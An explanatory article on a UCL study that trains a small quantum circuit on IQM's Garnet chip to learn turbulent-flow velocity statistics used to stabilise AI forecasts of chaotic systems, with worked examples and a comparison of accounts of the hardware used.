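# The UCL quantum-AI chaos experiment on IQM's 20-qubit computer: what the quantum hardware calculated, and what takes weeks

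## Background: chaos, long-run statistics and quantum sampling

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a two-stage method for forecasting chaotic systems such as turbulent flows. In the first stage, a small quantum circuit learns a probability distribution from simulation data. In the second, an ordinary AI model trains on simulation data with that distribution (the Q-Prior) as an extra constraint, then makes the forecasts on conventional hardware alone. *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a preprint, and the journal *Science Advances* published the study on 17 April 2026. Its four authors, Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney, work at University College London (UCL).

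The quantum circuit supplies statistics. It never solves the equations of a flow or predicts the flow's next state. Statistics can help a forecast because of how chaos works.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness in them, and yet two nearly equal starting states end up far apart. The logistic map, a standard textbook case, shows this with a single number x between 0 and 1. Each step replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Here are two copies, one starting at 0.3000 and the other at 0.3001:

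| Step | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.41 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 | 0.49 |

The gap grows unevenly, but on average it doubles at every step (0.0001 doubled twelve times is 0.41). The Lyapunov time is the time a small gap takes, on average, to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. For the logistic map it is 1.44 steps. Knowing the starting state more precisely helps only a little, because making the initial gap a thousand times smaller keeps the two copies close for only about ten more steps.

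Turbulence behaves in the same way. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (*Staying on the Attractor*, 2026) simulated a three-dimensional turbulent flow twice, starting from states that differed by 0.1%. The difference grew by a factor of e every 1.15 turnover times (a turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to go round once). The correlation between the two flows stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and was below 0.5 after ten.

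A forecast stays accurate for more Lyapunov times if its initial error is smaller, so there is no sharp cut-off. Wang and colleagues follow a common rule of thumb and do not expect a forecast to match the true trajectory beyond roughly one Lyapunov time. They judge longer forecasts by their statistics.

The logistic map shows why this is sensible. From almost any starting value, it spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. Both copies in the table have these same long-run shares, although after a dozen steps neither is any use for predicting the other. A forecaster who knows the shares but has lost track of the trajectory gets a mean squared error of 0.125 by guessing 0.5 at every step. Drawing each guess at random from the correct distribution doubles the error to 0.25, even though only the random draws visit the various values at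 the right rate. Past the horizon of predictability, a constant forecast can therefore have the lower squared error even though the real system seldom takes that value. Dai and colleagues argue similarly that a turbulence model that minimises pointwise error over long horizons learns to output the average of all the futures still possible, which is a single field without their variation.

### Surrogate models and how their rollouts fail

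The conventional way to predict a flow is a full simulation, which solves the flow's equations numerically on a fine grid, step by step in time. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) describes the usual reason for seeking an alternative, which is that the computation required grows with the number of variables until it becomes the bottleneck. A surrogate model is an AI model that learns from simulation data to predict the flow faster. It typically takes the state of the flow at one moment and predicts the state a short time later. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. A long forecast made this way is called a rollout.

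The model is usually trained on true states from the simulation, but during a rollout each prediction becomes the input for the next. The model has not been trained on these slightly wrong inputs, so its errors can build up.

Two kinds of failure matter most for the UCL study. One is drift, in which the predicted flow keeps moving but its properties diverge from those of the real flow. Dai and colleagues show a model whose total energy stayed in the normal range while its enstrophy, a measure of how much small-scale spinning motion the flow contains, rose to twenty times the correct value. *Surrogate modeling of drift-reduced Braginskii turbulence with resistivity-conditioned Koopman neural operators* (2026) describes errors accumulating in a model of plasma turbulence within only 12 prediction steps. That model belongs to the same broad family as the UCL team's classical model, since both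 encode the flow into variables that evolve by a linear rule.

The other failure is collapse to a static field, where the forecast settles into one pattern and stops changing. It happened in the UCL team's own channel-flow test. Without the Q-Prior, Wang and colleagues found almost no turbulent kinetic energy in the forecast, meaning that the predicted velocities barely fluctuated around their average. Coveney names both failures in an interview for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026), saying that the predictions of classical models "eventually drift or collapse to an unphysical static state". (Some surrogates also blow up, with the energy growing without limit.)

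Chaos amplifies errors too slowly to explain all of this. In the turbulence that Dai and colleagues studied, it would turn a 5% error into one of about 14% over roughly one turnover time, and their baseline model had already failed by then. The model itself made errors grow faster. In the worst direction they could find for each, one step of the true dynamics enlarged a small error by a factor of 1.036, while one step of the trained model enlarged it by 2.86. *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the UCL team's follow-up study, likewise distinguishes losing the exact trajectory, which is unavoidable, from drifting into states the real system never visits, which is avoidable.

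A remedy therefore has to keep the surrogate among realistic states, but it doesn't have to predict the flow's exact long-term path. One candidate is a statistical constraint during training, which need not come from a quantum computer. Dai and colleagues used a purely classical method. They ran extra simulations from the kinds of unrealistic state in which their model tended to fail, then trained the model on the results. This raised the median time to failure from 21 steps to 721. Their flow and models differ from the UCL team's, so this result can't be used to rank the two approaches.

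### The invariant measure and the velocity at single points

The long-run shares of the logistic map are an example of an invariant measure, the distribution describing how often a chaotic system visits each of its possible states over the long run. "Invariant" has an exact meaning. Write T for one step of the system, A for any region of states, and μ for the share of time spent in a region. Then

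μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

where T⁻¹(A) is the set of states that will be in A one step later. Let A be the values below 0.1, whose share is 20.48%. A value gets there in one step only if it is now below 0.0257 or above 0.9743, and each of those two end pieces has a share of 10.24%. The two sides agree. Individual values keep moving, and the distribution stays put.

For a flow, one state is the entire velocity field. The UCL team represents its two-dimensional fields on a grid of 64 × 64 points, so a state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the invariant measure is a distribution over such lists. This distribution includes every relation between the fluid's motion in one place and its motion in another at the same moment.

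The distribution of velocity at single points is much simpler. It is a histogram of how often each speed occurs across the grid points of all snapshots. Randomly shuffling the points within every snapshot would leave this histogram unchanged, but the result would no longer be recognisable as a flow. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on the channel-flow data. They measured how the directions of motion at four separate points fit together and got 0.882, on a scale where 1 is perfect order. Scrambling the directions separately at each point reduced the measure to below 0.01 without changing any single-point distribution.

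The original study describes the distribution that the quantum circuit learned as the invariant measure throughout, but the follow-up more precisely classes the original Q-Prior as the single-site case, which cannot resolve spatial correlations. It is also somewhat unclear what the circuit's outputs represented, though neither of the original study's two descriptions is of a distribution over whole flow states. In the main text, Wang and colleagues assign each possible output to a point on the grid, with a probability that follows the fluid's speed there. In a supplementary section, they describe histograms of velocity.

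A velocity histogram would reveal a forecast that had relaxed to a smooth average, because averaging narrows the spread of speeds, but not one that repeated a single realistic snapshot forever. A map of typical speed at each grid point is a weaker test for static fields, since a frozen average field could match it rather well.

The classical model has to learn from the simulation data how one state leads to the next, because the Q-Prior records only how often values occur and contains no law of motion. The Q-Prior only penalises the model when its predicted values have the wrong distribution. Popular accounts tend to claim more than this. Highfield, in *From Turbulence to Treatments*, likens the Q-Prior to a "physics cheat sheet" and writes that it helps to teach the AI the laws of physics.

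### Sampling from a quantum circuit

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1. Before the measurement it can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result. A register of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes: four for two qubits, 1,024 for ten and 32,768 for fifteen. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and so can cancel or reinforce each other as the circuit runs. The chance of reading out a particular string x follows the Born rule:

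p(x) = |amplitude of x|²

The probabilities of all 2ⁿ strings add up to 1.

A two-qubit example shows how a circuit shapes a distribution. The first circuit starts both qubits at 0 and rotates each so that its amplitude is 0.866 for 0 and 0.5 for 1. Squaring these amplitudes gives a 75% chance of 0 and a 25% chance of 1. The qubits are independent, so the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear with probabilities of 56.25%, 18.75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The second circuit also starts both qubits at 0, but it rotates only the first and then applies a gate that flips the second whenever the first is 1. It produces 00 with a probability of 75% and 11 with a probability of 25%, and never 01 or 10. Each qubit still has a 25% chance of giving 1, but their results always match because the gate has created a link between them, called entanglement.

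An ordinary program could imitate that result by drawing one random bit and writing it down twice, so the example doesn't demonstrate quantum superiority. It does illustrate the difference between having many possible strings and having strings whose parts depend on one another, which people often confuse. Wang and colleagues point out in the follow-up that qubits without any entanglement already spread over all 2ⁿ strings. That spread is of little use by itself, and entanglement allows the parts of a string to depend on one another.

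A Born machine is a quantum circuit with adjustable gates whose measurement results serve as random samples from a learned distribution. The adjustable quantities are mostly rotation angles like the ones above. Training changes them until the circuit produces each string about as often as it appears in the data. In the UCL experiment, the circuit started every run with all qubits at 0 and no flow field loaded. Only the conventional computer used the flow data, running a program that compared the circuit's samples with samples from the simulation and chose new angles.

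One run of the circuit, ending in a measurement, is called a shot and yields one string of bits. A ten-qubit shot returns only ten bits, however many amplitudes the state has, so it takes many shots to see the distribution. Highfield's description of quantum computers as machines that "explore many possible solutions at once" is therefore a poor guide to this experiment. Wang and colleagues took 20,000 shots per training round. If these were spread evenly over the 1,024 outcomes of ten qubits, each outcome would appear about 20 times, with a random scatter of between four and five. Over the 32,768 outcomes of fifteen qubits, the average would be less than one each. Such samples can show the broad shape of a distribution, but they are too small to measure every probability in it accurately.

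Quantum hardware is also noisy. Its gates are slightly inaccurate, its qubits lose their quantum state within microseconds, and its readout sometimes reads a 0 as a 1. These errors change the distribution the machine samples from, so taking more shots does not average them away, and they grow as the circuit gets larger. For much of the study, the UCL team avoided them by using an emulator, a program on an ordinary computer that calculates what a noise-free quantum circuit would do. Emulators are practical for circuits of ten or fifteen qubits.

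### The three test systems

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a single quantity that varies along a line. One term makes small ripples grow and another damps the finest ones, producing a pattern that never repeats. Quanta Magazine (2018) compares this pattern to a flame front flickering as it advances through fuel. The UCL team used 512 points along the line and trained the quantum circuit on an emulator.

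Two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow is a flat layer of fluid under a steady force that varies across the layer as a sine wave, so that neighbouring bands feel pushes in opposite directions. It obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, and here too the circuit ran on an emulator. Wang and colleagues give its Lyapunov time as 500 steps, which would make their 1,000-step rollouts about two Lyapunov times long. (The caption to one of their figures implies about 100 steps instead, and so about ten Lyapunov times.)

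Turbulent channel flow is turbulent flow between two walls. It is the only one of the three systems for which the team trained the circuit on quantum hardware. The data came from a conventional three-dimensional simulation on a grid of 1024 × 192 × 192 points. The team took a two-dimensional slice across the channel and reduced it to 64 × 64 points. Fluid constantly passes through the slice from outside, so no self-contained equation governs the flow within it, and a surrogate has to work from the data alone.

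## Documents and interviews: which machine was used and where it stood

The UCL team obtained its published hardware results mainly from Garnet, a 20-qubit superconducting chip made by the Finnish company IQM, which it used through IQM's cloud service. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich supplied conventional computers. LRZ also has IQM quantum computers, and the team apparently tried to use one, but it is unclear whether any runs on it contributed to the published figures.

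The news coverage of April 2026 left it unclear where the quantum computer stood. UCL's press office described a 20-qubit IQM computer linked to conventional supercomputing resources at LRZ, and trade outlets repeated the wording, including Lab News in *Research claims quantum boost for computer efficiency*. Strictly, the wording places only the conventional computers at LRZ, but a reader could just as well take it to mean that both machines stood there.

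### Four accounts side by side

The other accounts come from people closer to the work. Maida Wang and Xiao Xue ran the hardware experiments, and Wang and colleagues describe the set-up in the paper. Peter Coveney, the senior author, answered questions about it in the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's interview, published on 11 June 2026. On 22 June, the manufacturer, IQM, published its own account, *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can’t Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026), which quotes Coveney, Wang and Xue.

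| Account | Quantum hardware | What LRZ provided |
|---|---|---|
| UCL press release, April 2026, as repeated by Lab News | A 20-qubit IQM computer | Conventional supercomputing |
| Wang and colleagues, version of March 2026 | IQM hardware, "mainly" Garnet | BEAST, a cluster of graphics processors |
| Coveney, interview of 11 June 2026 | IQM hardware, reached through the IQM Resonance cloud | Conventional computing |
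| IQM, 22 June 2026 | Garnet, after early trials on both Garnet and another chip, Sirius | A quantum device that had problems "at certain points" |

All four are compatible with a published result from Garnet and classical training at LRZ. Only IQM mentions a quantum device at LRZ.

Wang and colleagues used BEAST both to train the forecasting model and to run their emulator. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the Kolmogorov flow, the quantum part of the study was therefore emulated on LRZ's graphics processors.

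For the channel flow, BEAST and the quantum computer had to exchange data throughout the circuit's training. In an early version of the preprint, Wang and colleagues assign the conventional half of every training round to BEAST. This is presumably what "linked" refers to. The two machines don't have to be in the same building, because 20,000 strings of ten bits come to only about 25 kilobytes.

The exchange ended once the circuit had finished training. IQM says the processor was used "exactly once, offline", which must mean one period of training that included a great many runs. In the interview, Coveney says he plans future work with LRZ to couple quantum and classical processors more closely, in a single loop for both training and forecasting.

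### Whether a quantum computer at LRZ contributed

According to IQM, its device at LRZ had problems during the work, and the team continued on the cloud service. IQM doesn't identify the device or say which runs were affected. Coveney mentions only the cloud. The two accounts are consistent if the LRZ runs were early trials and all the paper's results came from the cloud. They would also fit, though slightly less well, if the paper includes a few LRZ results that Coveney left out of a short answer.

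Wang and colleagues also show results from Sirius, which they tried first and found too inaccurate. These results are enough to explain the word "mainly" in the paper, so it need not mean that some published results came from LRZ.

Neither IQM nor LRZ had an obvious reason to invent these details. IQM's article is marketing material written by one of its marketing managers, who would be unlikely to make up trouble with an IQM machine at a prominent customer. LRZ would have benefited from claiming that the quantum calculation ran on its premises, yet it published an interview attributing it to the cloud. So all the published Garnet results probably came from the cloud. Job records from the hardware runs would settle the question by showing which machine executed each circuit.

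The name Garnet isn't enough to identify the computer used, because IQM uses it for a chip architecture, and more than one computer could contain such a chip. The photographs aren't conclusive either. Lab News captions a picture supplied by IQM as the computer "used for the research", but Wang and colleagues, who also print pictures from IQM, call theirs "representative images".

Coveney and IQM also do not say where the cloud machine is. Users of a cloud service send circuits over the internet and receive measurement results, so they do not need to know where the machine is.

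### LRZ's own quantum computers

LRZ had at least two IQM systems during the relevant period. The older one, Q-Exa, also has 20 qubits, so it is easy to confuse with the cloud machine. IQM's *Germany launches its first hybrid quantum computer at Leibniz Supercomputing Centre* (2024) announced on 18 June that Q-Exa had become part of LRZ's supercomputer, SuperMUC-NG, after successful test runs. Germany's research ministry had put more than 40 million euros into the project, and LRZ was to open the system to researchers soon afterwards.

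The newer computer is the 54-qubit Euro-Q-Exa, which LRZ hosts and operates. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputing, marked the computer's inauguration on 12 February 2026 and said an upgrade to 150 qubits was due by the end of the year.

Euro-Q-Exa is very unlikely to have produced the turbulence results. It has the wrong number of qubits, and researchers could only start using it two months before the paper came out, by which time the preprint had included hardware results for a while. Q-Exa is a better candidate for the device that caused trouble, because it comes from the right manufacturer and had been in place since 2024, but this is an inference. It is also unclear whether Q-Exa has the same type of chip as the cloud Garnet.

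Product names also cause confusion. In their pictures, Wang and colleagues label the Garnet computer an "IQM Radiance 20", and LRZ describes Euro-Q-Exa as based on IQM's Radiance system. A report that the UCL group used "an IQM Radiance" could therefore refer to either machine, and to either of two studies.

### The separate protein study on Euro-Q-Exa

Coveney's group did use Euro-Q-Exa, to simulate a protein. The LRZ interview covers this project and the turbulence work together, although its introduction calls them separate series of experiments. BEAST appears in both projects. In the protein study it was connected to Euro-Q-Exa, so a quantum computer and a conventional cluster at LRZ did work together.

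The protein is a G protein-coupled receptor, one of a large family of molecules that pass signals into cells. This one cuts its own chain in two, and the group wanted to know how the energy changes as the bond breaks. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a simulation of 1,173,254 atoms in three layers:

- Most of the atoms belong to the surrounding membrane and water. Conventional computers treat the atoms of this outer layer as balls on springs that obey Newton's laws.
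- Around the site of the cut, 175 atoms get a cheap approximate quantum-mechanical treatment, again on conventional computers.
- At the centre, 26 electrons can occupy 26 orbitals. Each orbital has one place for an electron of either spin, which makes 52 places and requires 52 qubits.

Garnet's 20 qubits were too few to represent that innermost problem, but Euro-Q-Exa's 54 are just enough. If half the electrons have each spin, each half can be arranged in 10,400,600 ways, and squaring that number gives the roughly 100 trillion arrangements that Highfield mentions. The quantum computer samples arrangements that are likely to matter, and conventional processors use the sample to calculate the energy. Coveney said in June that the samples contained more than a million arrangements and that processing them took about an hour on up to 1,200 graphics processors.

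In both the protein study and the turbulence study, a quantum circuit supplies samples and conventional machines do the rest. The protein samples represent arrangements of electrons in a molecule, while the turbulence samples represent the velocity statistics of a flow. The protein work is also no evidence that the quantum step improves forecasting. Coveney described its results as very close to those obtained without the quantum computer, and Highfield writes that there was no obvious advantage to using one. The group posted the protein preprint on 16 October 2026, six months after the turbulence paper appeared.

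### From the first preprint to publication

Wang and colleagues posted the first version of the turbulence preprint on 26 July 2025 and the fifth on 13 March 2026. *Science Advances* published the study on 17 April. The hardware runs took place before April 2026, the publication date that some news reports give for the experiment.

An early version of the paper already contains the channel-flow forecasts made with a hardware-trained Q-Prior. It shows the average velocity, energy spectrum and turbulent kinetic energy beside the emulator's results, and lists Garnet as the main chip. This version very probably dates from 2025, since it cites as preprints two works that the fifth version cites in their 2025 journal form. At least a first set of hardware results thus existed months before Euro-Q-Exa opened.

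The team's claims became bolder over the same period. The early version has a section on "quantum memory efficiency". In the abstract of a later version, titled *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos*, the team claims a "memory advantage". By the fifth version, the team had added "with Practical Quantum Advantage" to the title.

That phrase can mislead, because people often take quantum advantage to mean speed. In the middle version, Wang and colleagues say they use the quantum computer "not for speed" but to learn a compressed statistical model. Coveney similarly says in the LRZ interview that the advantage lies in representation and memory, and that better forecasts follow from it. Wang went further in a press statement quoted by Lab News, saying that the method "appears to demonstrate" an advantage in the sense that the quantum computer outperforms what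 classical computing alone can do. That is a claim about every possible classical method, and a comparison with a handful of classical models can't establish it.

Lab News also writes that the team fed data about the complex system to the quantum computer. This is wrong if taken literally, since the flow data stayed on conventional hardware.

### Funding and IQM's support

Lab News names UCL and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) as funders, with support from IQM and LRZ. In the preprint's acknowledgements, Wang and colleagues thank the European Commission for two grants through CompBioMed, a centre of excellence for computational biomedicine. They also thank EPSRC for two grants, one for a consortium on engineering simulations and one for software for the largest supercomputers. They list a 2024–2025 award of computing time from the US Department of Energy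 at its Oak Ridge and Argonne facilities, but do not link it to any particular calculation in the study.

IQM's contribution was access to its quantum processors. Coveney remarks in IQM's article that most people who say they do quantum computing never touch a quantum device, and that access at this scale is often expensive. None of the four authors gives an IQM affiliation.

IQM still has a commercial interest in the result, and its article quotes Coveney's view that IQM is the most interesting of the manufacturers the group deals with. These close ties are a reason to check the comparisons behind the claimed benefit carefully. However, the team also published unflattering findings about IQM's hardware, including the poor distributions from Sirius and a general warning that errors rise markedly as circuits on IQM's processors get larger.

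## The hardware run: what ten qubits calculated

After training, ten qubits on Garnet produced random samples distributed roughly like the velocities in the turbulent channel flow. The training loop between Garnet and a program on a graphics processor yielded a final set of about 240 gate angles. The circuit's output distribution with these angles is the Q-Prior.

Wang, Xue and Coveney (2025) call the circuit a "quantum circuit Born machine" in *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems*, the first version of the preprint. The March 2026 version uses the term "quantum generator", but the principle is the same. Its long supplement contains most of the detail about the hardware run, though some of the supplement's figures conflict with those in the main text.

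### From snapshots to a target distribution

The channel-flow data include 595 snapshots of a slice across the channel, with 192 × 192 grid points in each. This makes about 22 million values for each component of the velocity. Ten qubits can only produce 1,024 different strings, so a conventional program first sorts the values into bins and counts them. With 1,024 bins, each bin gets its own ten-bit string, for example from 0000000000 for the slowest fluid to 1111111111 for the fastest. The share of values in a bin is the probability with which the circuit should produce that string. (The main text describes another scheme, in which each string stands for a place on the grid. Velocity bins are more likely, though the evidence is mixed.)

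An ordinary computer can count 22 million values in about a second, so the target histogram is available before the quantum computer runs. The circuit also produces roughly the same distribution, but from a list of angles instead of a table. Wang and colleagues stress that the training needs only samples, not a formula for the distribution. That would be valuable for a distribution too large to tabulate, but a histogram of velocities at single points is small enough to tabulate.

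### The circuit

Every run starts with all ten qubits at 0. The gates then act in layers. In each layer every qubit goes through three rotations, and CZ gates link neighbouring qubits. Wang and colleagues write the whole circuit as

U(θ) = ∏ₗ [ ∏ⱼ Rx(ψⱼₗ) Rz(φⱼₗ) Ry(θⱼₗ) × ∏ CZⱼₖ ]

where l numbers the layers, j numbers the qubits and the last product covers the neighbouring pairs j and k. The rotation angles θ, φ and ψ are the only adjustable quantities. Ten qubits with three rotations each in eight layers have 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 of them, which matches the figure of about 240 that Wang and colleagues list for Garnet. In one passage they mention only Rx rotations, but then 240 angles would need 24 layers, and they used no more than eight.

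An Ry rotation by θ gives a qubit that starts in 0 an amplitude of cos(θ/2) for 0 and sin(θ/2) for 1. Rx mixes the two amplitudes in a similar way but introduces imaginary numbers, and Rz changes only their phases.

A CZ (controlled-Z) gate reverses the sign of the amplitude if both of its qubits are 1, and otherwise does nothing. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so the reversed sign doesn't immediately change them. It can change them once a later rotation adds that amplitude to another, because two amplitudes that would have reinforced each other may now cancel.

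It follows that CZ gates at the very end of a circuit can't change the measured distribution, so eight layers give only seven useful rounds of entangling. (Read strictly, the formula puts each layer's CZ gates before its rotations, while the text puts them after. The results are identical, because in the first case the opening round of CZ gates acts on qubits that are all at 0 and does nothing.)

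### Shots and readout errors

Garnet ran the circuit 20,000 times for each setting of the angles, which Wang and colleagues list as the maximum number of shots that IQM's chips allowed.

Readout errors distort the counts. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a qubit should give 1 in 80% of runs, but that the readout turns 5% of the 1s into 0s and 2% of the 0s into 1s. The recorded share of 1s is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 76.4%. An experimenter can measure the two error rates beforehand by preparing qubits in known states, and can then undo the distortion:

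(0.764 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.80

For ten qubits, the full version of this correction requires a table of 1,024 × 1,024 error rates. The UCL team used M3 (matrix-free measurement mitigation), which avoids building and inverting the whole table by working only with the strings that appeared. M3 corrects only readout errors, so gate errors remain in the samples.

### The loss

The program on the graphics processor then has to put a number on the difference between the circuit's samples and the data. Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function with a high value if two outcomes are similar and a low value if they are not. For N samples x from the data and M samples y from the circuit, the loss is

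L(θ) = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + 1/(M(M−1)) · Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − 2/(NM) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums cover pairs of different samples. In words, it is the average similarity within the data, plus the average similarity within the circuit's samples, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from chance and the loss is close to zero. Wang and colleagues require the kernel to be "characteristic". This means that, given unlimited samples, the loss reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical.

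A kernel that treats nearby bins as similar penalizes a sample that lands one bin away from the correct one much less than a sample that lands at the far end. A plain comparison of bins would penalize both equally. The kernel is useful when many bins contain only about 20 samples and neighbouring counts differ by chance.

The team's training algorithm minimises MMD alone. Elsewhere in the supplement, Wang and colleagues mention two other comparisons, one of which checks that the highest peaks of the two histograms agree. It is unclear how much these comparisons influenced the angles.

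### One update with two qubits

A version with two qubits and four velocity bins is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the target shares be 10% for 00 (the slowest fluid), 40% for 01, 40% for 10 and 10% for 11 (the fastest). The circuit uses Ry rotations only. It rotates the first qubit by 90° and the second by an adjustable angle b, applies a CZ gate, and rotates the second qubit by another 90°. Following the amplitudes through these steps gives

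p(01) = p(10) = (1 + sin b)/4

p(00) = p(11) = (1 − sin b)/4

Training starts at b = 0, where all four strings have a probability of 25%. For the kernel, take 1 for two samples in the same bin, 0.5 for neighbouring bins, 0.0625 for bins two apart and 0.002 for bins three apart. The average similarity is then 0.5900 within the target, 0.4534 within the circuit's output and 0.4907 between the two, so the loss is

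0.5900 + 0.4534 − 2 × 0.4907 = 0.0620

The next step is to work out whether raising or lowering b reduces the loss. One standard way is to run the circuit at b + 90° and again at b − 90°. Here the first run gives only 01 and 10, with 50% each, and the second gives only 00 and 11. For each outcome, half the difference between its probabilities in the two runs is the rate at which its probability changes with b. So p(01) and p(10) rise by 0.25 per radian, while p(00) and p(11) fall by 0.25 per radian. Putting these rates into the loss gives a slope of −0.2065 per radian, so increasing b reduces the loss. With a step size of 2, b goes up by 2 × 0.2065 = 0.413 radians, or 23.7°.

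On the next run, the first two rotations produce amplitudes of 0.692 for 00, 0.145 for 01, 0.692 for 10 and 0.145 for 11. The CZ gate changes the last of these to −0.145. The final rotation then mixes the amplitudes of 00 and 01 with each other, and does the same with 10 and 11. This results in 0.387, 0.592, 0.592 and 0.387. The squares are the new probabilities:

| | b | p(00) | p(01) | p(10) | p(11) | Loss |
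|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0620 |
| After one update | 23.7° | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.0068 |
| Target | 36.9° | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |

One update cuts the loss by almost 90%. Without the CZ gate, the two qubits would be independent, and no choice of angles could make 01 and 10 each four times as common as either 00 or 11.

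A real machine has to estimate these probabilities from counts. If a string has a probability of 25%, 20,000 shots produce it about 5,000 times, give or take 61, so the estimates in this small example would be very accurate. The channel-flow circuit is harder to train because it has 240 angles that affect one another, and the same number of shots is spread over far more strings.

### Fifty rounds in under eleven hours

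For the channel flow, Wang and colleagues used qubits 1 to 10 of Garnet's 20 and trained the circuit for 50 rounds, or epochs, with 20,000 shots in each. They put the quantum runtime at under 11 hours. They cite IQM's benchmark paper, *Technology and Performance Benchmarks of IQM's 20-Qubit Quantum Computer* (2024), by Abdurakhimov and colleagues, for data on the chip's gates.

When the team refers to a single use of the quantum computer, it means this whole period of training. In the article published by IQM, Wang says they did not "need to communicate between the quantum computer and the high-performance computer every time", which is true only of the forecasting model's 500 training epochs. Training the circuit took at least 50 exchanges, because the graphics processor synchronised with the quantum hardware at each iteration.

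The experiment may have used many more circuit runs than rounds. One run per round would come to a million shots over 11 hours, or one every 40 milliseconds, which is extremely slow for a chip whose qubits lose their state within microseconds. Either most of the time went on calibration, data transfer, waiting or other things besides shots, or each round involved extra runs to find the gradient. The method in the two-qubit example takes two extra runs per angle, so 240 angles would need 480 runs, just under the limit of 500 circuits in a job on Garnet. Fifty such rounds would take 480 million shots, or one every 82 microseconds, which is probably near the chip's limit. Wang and colleagues don't say which method they used on the hardware, but 11 hours is enough for a few hundred runs per round at most.

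The researchers also tried 8,000 shots per round instead of 20,000, and the final forecasting model's performance changed by less than 5%. The relative chance scatter in each bin would have been about 1.6 times as large, so the model seems to need only the broad shape of the distribution. This means the method can use less time on the quantum computer, but it also suggests that a rough histogram from any source might work as well.

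### What went wrong, and the fixes

On Sirius, the chip that the team tried first, the training did not converge well. Wang and colleagues blame the chip's accuracy, the limited connections between its qubits and the sensitivity of fine histograms to noise. They give these specifications for the two chips (medians, where the property varies between qubits):

| Property | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
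| Qubits | 16 | 20 |
| Layout | Star | Grid |
| Accuracy of single-qubit rotations | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Accuracy of CZ gates | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Accuracy of a pair of "move" operations | 98.96% | Not listed |
| Time to lose energy (T1) | 29 microseconds | 39 microseconds |
| Time to lose phase (T2, echo) | 30 microseconds | 17 microseconds |

Sirius preserves the phase of its qubits for longer, but its weakness is in the two-qubit gates. The qubits in a star layout connect only through a shared centre, so the machine has to move the state of one qubit there before another can interact with it, and each pair of moves adds errors. In the interview with the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Coveney says that two-qubit accuracy and precise measurement matter more to the method than the number of qubits.

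The medians allow a rough estimate of how often a circuit run escapes error. Ten qubits in a row have nine neighbouring pairs, so eight layers contain 72 CZ gates. If errors occur independently, the chance that none of these gates fails on Garnet is

0.9929⁷² ≈ 0.60

On Sirius the same calculation gives 28%, or about 13% if every CZ gate needs its own pair of moves. These are estimates from published medians, and the UCL team did not measure them. Including the rotations would lower Garnet's figure to about 55%, assuming IQM's software merges the three rotations on each qubit into one. If some of the circuit's neighbouring qubits weren't neighbours on the chip, the software would also have had to add CZ gates.

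At least one gate on Garnet probably went wrong in about four or five runs out of ten, but some errors barely change the string that comes out. The optimiser worked with Garnet's real output, including its flaws, so it could choose angles that partly made up for any steady error. It couldn't do much about random errors, which tend to flatten the distribution.

When the team moved to Garnet, they also cut the number of bins from 1,024 to 256. This raises the average count per bin from 20 to 78 and reduces the typical scatter from 22% to 11%. In the supplement's plots, Garnet's distribution is clearly better than Sirius's, but some of the improvement may come from the coarser bins. The cut also makes the circuit look less economical, because it has about 240 angles, almost as many as the 255 numbers needed to specify a 256-bin histogram whose shares add up to 1.

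The supplement's remarks on resolution are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues coarsened the histogram because fine histograms are sensitive to noise. A few paragraphs later, they write that higher-resolution distributions were more robust against noise, while low-resolution ones tended to collapse. Both could be true of different tests, but they don't specify the tests.

Some runs collapsed, with a disproportionate number of shots returning all 0s or all 1s. Wang and colleagues attribute this to passing disturbances in the hardware. They discarded these rounds and averaged the remaining histograms over repeated trials. This is a sensible precaution, but it selects data by its result. If the lowest velocity bin really is well filled, a filter against all-zero strings could remove correct samples. The size of the effect depends on the threshold, which they don't give.

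The choice of optimiser also mattered. Adam and COBYLA both produced noisy distributions on the hardware. Adam follows the gradient, adapting its step sizes as it goes, while COBYLA compares the loss at different settings without using a gradient. L-BFGS, which uses a series of gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, converged most steadily. However, its plotted result also used the M3 readout correction, which the caption doesn't mention for Adam or COBYLA, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the optimiser.

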